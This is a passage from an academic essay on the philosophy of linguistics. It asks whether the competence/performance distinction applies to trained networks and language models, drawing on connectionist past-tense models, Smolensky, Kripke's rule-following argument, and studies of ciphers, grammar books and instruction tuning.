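A test on a model can't refute an account that only describes what speakers know. The toy grammar doesn't describe how anyone learned agreement, so a model that learns agreement from text doesn't contradict it. Finding a single agreement rule in a model also doesn't show that people have one rule rather than separate rules for singular and plural. Evidence for that has to come from studying people, for example from the patterns of loss and revision that Evans and Davies described.

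Culler's account of literary competence is in a similar position. He thought that readers learn the conventions, so he could accept that a model had learned them from text. The model's success would be a problem only for the view that learning to read a poem requires having lived a human life.

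## Why the distinction is hard to draw for a system that was only trained

Whether a language model has competence of its own is a separate question from what it shows about people. Chomsky's distinction assumes a speaker who has some knowledge and applies it well or badly. According to Millière, critics of neural networks long held that such systems only approximate linguistic behaviour statistically and can't capture the competence behind it. There are better reasons to doubt that the distinction fits a trained network, though some count against it much more than others.

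### One set of weights for the rules and their use

Suppose a programmer writes a program that forms the past tense of English verbs. It has a list of irregular forms such as "went", a rule that adds "-ed", and a procedure that checks the list before applying the rule. If the program produces "goed", the programmer can find out whether "went" is missing from the list or the procedure failed to check it. The first is a fault in the program's knowledge, and the second is a fault in how it uses that knowledge.

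In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that produced the past tense of English verbs without a list of irregular forms or a rule for adding "-ed". It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and a weight between every input and every output. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network learned the irregular verbs, then began adding "-ed" to some of them, and later produced the correct forms again. Children go through a similar stage, in which they say "goed" after months of saying "went".

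If a child has stored the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd for learning other verbs to remove it. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) explains why this loss is unsurprising in a network. (Connectionism is the modelling of the mind with networks of simple units.) The weights that produce "went" are also used for every other verb, so they are reliable only alongside a particular vocabulary.

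A toy network with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let the score for adding "-ed" be *g* + *v*, where *g* is a weight that all verbs share and *v* belongs to one verb. The network adds "-ed" if the score is above zero. After training on a few irregular verbs, *g* may be 0 and *v* for "go" may be −1, so "go" gets no "-ed". Training on hundreds of regular verbs then pushes *g* up to 3. The score for "go" is now 2 and the network produces "goed", although the weight for "go" has not changed. To correct the error while *g* stays at 3, further training has to lower that weight to −3 or less.

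In the toy network, one could still call *g* the rule and *v* the exception. This is impossible in Rumelhart and McClelland's network, because each verb is a pattern of sounds over units that other verbs also use, so the rule and the exceptions are spread over the same weights. The input activates the units, and the weights turn this activity directly into an output, without a separate procedure that consults the weights.

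Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) replied that the network didn't have the rule. The rule for regular verbs applies to any verb, however it sounds, but the network failed on some unfamiliar regular verbs and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They also pointed out that the stage of extra "-ed" endings was caused by a sudden change in the training vocabulary that children don't experience. Newer networks avoid most of the bizarre errors. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained one that learned the English past tense almost perfectly. So the errors were a fault of that early network, but the newer ones also have no separate list of irregular verbs and rule for regular ones.

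Smolensky argued that rules describe a network approximately, much as classical mechanics describes a system that obeys quantum mechanics. His example was a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance increases. Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance, isn't written down anywhere in the network. Many units each stand for a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, and each connection is a soft constraint, which other connections can outweigh. The network searches for the state with the highest "harmony", which measures how well a state satisfies all the constraints.

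The search is partly random, and a number called the temperature controls how random it is. In models of this kind, the probability of a state with harmony *H* at temperature *T* is proportional to

e^(*H*/*T*)

Suppose that a state which obeys Ohm's law has harmony 5, and one which breaks it has harmony 4. At a temperature of 1, the lawful state is only about 2.7 times as probable as the other. At 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as probable. The temperature falls as the search goes on, so if the problem has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it always obeys the law. With too little time it may break the law, and if the facts it receives contradict each other, it satisfies as many constraints as it can. Smolensky says that the network's competence consists of hard rules although its workings are soft throughout. (His "performance theory" is the set of equations that drive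 the network, so it corresponds to what linguists and philosophers would now more usefully call the mechanism.)

Programs that generate text from language models have a similar setting, the temperature *T*. They raise each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results. A low temperature turns a preference into something very like a rule. If "are" is six times as probable as "is", it becomes 36 times as probable at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60 million times as probable at 0.1.

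Lowering the temperature makes a model's most probable token nearly certain, whether or not it is grammatical. Smolensky could prove that his network would reach the right answer because he and a colleague had built the knowledge of circuits into it. Nobody has built English grammar into a language model, so researchers have to check, for each construction, whether the most probable continuations are grammatical.

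Another objection is that a grammar, by this analogy, is false of a network, because classical mechanics is strictly false. Engineers still use classical mechanics to explain why bridges stand, because physicists can say when the approximation holds and how large the error is. Smolensky held that cognitive science must likewise establish where a description in terms of rules is valid, and why. Researchers have only begun to do this for language models.

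The distinction between competence and performance doesn't require a separate store, because Chomsky never defined competence as a list that some procedure consults. Smolensky said that his target was psychological models in the form of computer programs, not formal grammars. But without a separate store, we lose the easiest way to find out what a system knows. And if a rule is only approximately true of a network, there is no sharp boundary between knowing the rule and not knowing it.

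### Training first and theory afterwards

A modeller used to start with a competence theory. For the past tense, she would write down what a speaker knows, look for an algorithm that uses this knowledge, and then write the program. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) says that classical cognitive science expected processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory, and that connectionism departs from this. Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures*, saying that making a symbolic competence theory both the starting point and the core of the explanation rests on illegitimate assumptions.

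The philosopher John Sutton describes the new order of work in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science* (1995). The connectionist begins with only a general description of the task, gives the network random weights and trains it. She then has a working system and a complete list of its weights, but little idea of how it does the task. She looks for larger patterns only after training, for example by damaging parts of the network to see what goes wrong. Andy Clark called this reversal "Marr-through-the-looking-glass".

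Another of these methods is cluster analysis. The researcher runs many inputs of each type through the network, records the activity of the hidden units (those between input and output), and averages it for each type. She then joins the two types with the most similar averages, and repeats this until all the types are in one tree. If the averages were (0.9, 0.2) for "boy", (0.8, 0.2) for "girl" and (0.1, 0.9) for "eat", she would join "boy" and "girl" first. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman did this with a small network he had trained to predict the next word in very simple sentences. The tree separated nouns from verbs, and among the nouns it separated living things from objects, although the training data did not label any of these categories.

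Does a tree like this explain what the network does, or only summarise it? Clark thinks a higher-level description is legitimate if it groups systems in an interesting and useful way. Two networks with quite different weights can produce much the same tree, and a list of weights wouldn't show what they have in common. Sutton objects that usefulness doesn't explain why the description works. He would require at least a loose connection between the higher-level description and the causes of the network's behaviour.

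Sutton's requirement seems right, and it is less demanding than it may sound. A tree drawn from a network's activity is only a summary if all it does is fit that activity. It begins to explain when it also lets us predict something else, such as which new words the network will confuse, or what the network will write after a researcher moves the activity for "boy" into the region for verbs. Elman's tree alone doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on the categories in the tree. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B is better evidence of such dependence, because changes to its activity could reverse the verb's number.

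Clark's abstract also contrasts two views of how a competence theory relates to a network. On the standard connectionist view, which he calls "Newtonian" and credits to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but knowledge of the theory, even tacit knowledge, doesn't cause that behaviour. On the "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the theory. The Newtonian view goes too far if it rules out tacit knowledge in advance, since on Davies's account only experiments can establish whether a network has it.

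Research on language models has partly restored the old order. Linguists developed the grammar behind BLiMP for human speakers, mostly before language models existed, and researchers then checked trained models against it. This protects researchers from reading patterns into a network after the fact, but someone who looks only for agreement and filler-gap dependencies won't find a category that a model uses and linguists have never named. In a discussion of the pitfalls of such top-down approaches, McClelland (2010) lists commitment to a particular structure of knowledge among their features.

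The distinction remains valid despite the reversal, since a theory can be true of a system whether someone wrote it before or after building the system. But the reversal makes the distinction harder to apply. An engineer who designed a cash register to add can say that it has malfunctioned when it gives the wrong total. Someone who extracts a theory from a finished network has to decide which outputs the theory should cover and which to count as errors, because nobody built the network to a specification of English.

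### What makes an output a mistake

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that the same difficulty arises for people. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

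All her earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5. The sceptic asks what fact about her behaviour or mind makes it true that she meant plus, not how other people could find out which function she meant.

More examples won't settle which rule a trained system is following. Budding gives the case of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils do. A picture of a dog with slitted pupils would separate those two rules, but however many pictures are used, other rules will agree on all of them and disagree about the next one.

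Kripke had two objections to the natural reply that she means plus because she is disposed to give sums. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 115 to 68 + 57. The dispositional account then implies that she means a function whose value is 115 for those numbers, which makes her answer correct. The account leaves no room for mistakes because her dispositions settle only what she will answer, while what she meant is supposed to settle what she *should* answer.

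Kripke noticed that this affects linguistics. Competence isn't a disposition, because it also covers sentences that speakers get wrong or could never finish. Kripke concluded that no fact about an individual makes it true that she follows one rule rather than another. He remarked in a footnote that, if this is right, linguists need to rethink how they use the ideas of rules and competence, even if these ideas are not meaningless.

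For a language model there is an additional problem, because its training rewards it for predicting mistakes. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, 3 per cent of writers put "is" where the grammar requires "are". If a network gives "is" the probability *q* and "are" the rest, its average surprisal is

−0.97 log₂(1 − *q*) − 0.03 log₂ *q*

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.19 bits, when *q*, the probability the network gives to "is", is exactly 0.03. A network that had learned the rule and made "is" almost impossible, with *q* at 0.001, would score worse, at about 0.30 bits, because it gave the error too low a probability. A program that samples from the better network will write "is" in about 3 per cent of such sentences, even though that network's probabilities are perfect by the standard of its training.

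One response is to accept that usage is the only standard. Witold Mańczak, the linguist whose ideas Borchmann applies to language models, held that rules and exceptions differ only in frequency, and that an error becomes a norm if enough people make it. The Romans called eighteen "two from twenty", and Italians now call it *diciotto*, "ten and eight". The first person to use the new form was presumably making a mistake, but the form is correct in Italian. This is a good account of how norms change, but raw frequency can't determine what is a mistake now, since a slip like "The moon emerge" can be more common than a correct sentence with a rarer message.

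Another reply is that what a speaker means depends on what she would say under idealised conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no distractions. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person with an unlimited brain would say, and that we can't specify the right improvements without first deciding which function she is supposed to be computing. Researchers can partly idealise a model by setting the temperature to zero, allowing more computation and repeating the question. In the example above, this would remove the 3 per cent of slips. But if most writers got a certain kind of sentence wrong, the idealised model would get it wrong every time, because idealisation can remove random variation but not errors the model learned from its training text.

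The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered a different answer in 1990, based on biological function. A male hoverfly that sees a passing female turns and flies to intercept her. Many rules fit the flights of every hoverfly that has ever lived, but only the flights that led males to females helped them reproduce. A male that misses has therefore failed to do what his steering mechanism is for, even if most males miss.

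Training selects weights somewhat as evolution selects organisms, so networks have functions in a similar sense. This gives the wrong standard for judging the grammar of a whole language model, because its weights were selected for predicting text, including writers' mistakes. It works better for a part of the model. An attention head that carries the number of the subject to the verb presumably kept its weights because verbs usually agree with their subjects. If, after "the keys to the cabinet", it carries the number of "cabinet" instead, it has failed to perform its function. But the model might also have a part that detects phrases where writers often make this mistake and raises the probability of "is", and that part would be working correctly. The same "is" could therefore come from a malfunction or a successful prediction, and researchers could tell which only by looking inside the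 model.

The model's sentence is ungrammatical by the standard of people's English. To count as a performance error in Chomsky's sense, it must also conflict with something the model itself knows. The usual evidence for such knowledge in people is that speakers notice and correct their own slips. A model could meet this condition if it rejected the "is" it had just written, and did so using the same representation of grammatical number that it normally uses to choose verbs.

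Kripke's argument is the most serious difficulty in this section. It refutes the idea that a model's competence can be inferred from its outputs or its training objective. The argument applies to people too, so it doesn't show that models are in a worse position. Linguists still attribute competence to people, although there is no generally accepted answer to Kripke.

### Knowledge that varies with the probable answer

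Someone who knows how to decode a simple cipher should be able to decode any message written in it, because the method is the same whether the message is a proverb or nonsense. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter stands for another a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "keys" into "xrlf".

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable English sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 also did better on familiar tasks. It could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the figures were 7/5 and 31. McCoy and colleagues argued that we should expect these differences from a system trained to predict text.

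Bayes' theorem helps to show what is strange about the cipher result. For a coded message *c* and a candidate sentence *s*,

P(*s* | *c*) is proportional to P(*c* | *s*) × P(*s*)

If the decoder has the correct shift and applies it without error, P(*c* | *s*) is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for all others, so the sentence's probability in English makes no difference. But a less certain decoder might assign P(*c* | *s*) a value of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a sentence with one different word. If the second sentence is 200 times as probable in English, multiplying P(*c* | *s*) by relative probability gives it a score of 2, against 0.9 for the correct sentence, and the decoder chooses it. If a sentence's probability affects the output, this therefore suggests that the system applies the rule with some uncertainty.

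We can't tell from a model's sensitivity to probability whether its uncertainty comes from a weak grasp of the rule or from slips in applying a rule it knows, letter by letter. People are also sensitive to probability. Proofreaders overlook a missing word in a familiar phrase because they see what they expect, but we don't conclude from this that they can't spell.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. If GPT-4 had struggled only because it had too little room for those steps, the effect of probability should have largely disappeared in o1-preview. McCoy and colleagues reported that o1-preview did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to write more steps when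 the answer was improbable. Models from 2026 may decode both kinds of sentence almost perfectly, in which case the test would need longer messages or less familiar ciphers to reveal any difference.

For grammar the effect seems to be smaller, since very rare words lowered models' average accuracy only slightly in White and Arase's tests.

Results like these blur the distinction, because there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model knows a rule. But the distinction remains, because a system can have partial knowledge and use it well or badly. Linguists already describe people's knowledge of rare constructions this way. A researcher can report the range over which the rule holds, such as how improbable or how long a sentence can be before accuracy falls. For Smolensky, that would be the range in which the classical approximation is good.

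### Models that have read the grammar books

The argument so far has treated models as learners that nobody taught any grammar. No programmer supplied the rules, but the training text includes textbooks, language courses and discussions of where to put an apostrophe. In this respect a model resembles the boys in Quine's Danish schools more than a three-year-old.

Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes tested what models can do with this kind of knowledge in *Large Linguistic Models* (2025). They asked several models to draw the structure of sentences, explain ambiguities and identify nested clauses. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the others. Given "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", it recognised the nesting and added another layer to it. The researchers also invented about 30 languages of about 40 words each and asked the models for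 the rule behind a sound pattern in each one. Because these languages were new, o1's success with them shows that it could analyse data instead of just repeating published analyses.

Smolensky anticipated the difference between this ability and fluent speech. He distinguished rules a system has memorised and follows one at a time from knowledge it has acquired through practice and can apply all at once. A beginner in a foreign language recites a rule, applies it slowly, and can't manage two rules together. Memorising a rule is quick, but the second kind of knowledge takes long experience of the rule in many contexts. In a network, both would be in the weights. Using the memorised rules builds the second kind of knowledge, until the system produces the answer before it recalls the rule.

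A study of translation suggests that explicit grammar rules in a prompt help a model very little. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Earlier researchers had found that a model could translate between Kalamang and English with moderate success when its prompt included a grammar book of the language. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences, and found that the examples accounted for almost all of the improvement. They found much the same with Nepali and Guarani.

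This fits Smolensky's account, since translating a sentence means satisfying many constraints at once. But grammatical information did help when Aycock and colleagues tested models on judging grammaticality and labelling the parts of words. A model that can explain a rule may therefore apply it when a task calls for explicit analysis, but rely on something else when it translates or writes.

Later training makes the distinction harder still to draw, because it changes which of a model's abilities appear. In 2023 Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared chatbots with the base models they came from. The base model ranked the same token first at about 78 per cent of the positions in a chatbot's answer, and most of the differences concerned style, such as linking phrases and disclaimers. Instruction tuning of that period seems to have selected among abilities the models already had. Instruction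 tuning can also hide abilities, as it did when White and Arase tested the largest Gemma by its sentence probabilities.

Newer models go through much more of this training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that turn out to be correct. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a mathematical problem at the first attempt, but that the base models caught up or did better when given hundreds of attempts. It would be too generous to say that the base models already had the competence and the training improved their performance. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. We wouldn't say that a person who needed that many attempts, and couldn't tell which one was right, knew how to solve the problem. Other researchers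 have reported that longer reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

A language model has read grammar books, which makes the distinction harder to apply, because a correct answer about a sentence may come from a textbook or from the knowledge the model writes with. But the books also give the model a standard of its own that its outputs can fail to meet, which Kripke's problem seemed to rule out. Clark's "rogue" view, in which one system has two aspects and only one of them embodies the theory, may describe such a model better than it described the networks of 1990. A researcher could test this by disabling the circuit that normally selects the verb. If the model then wrote "The keys to the cabinet is", but could still work out from the stated rule that the verb should be "are", it would have the rule in two forms, and anyone describing its competence would have to specify which form they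 meant.
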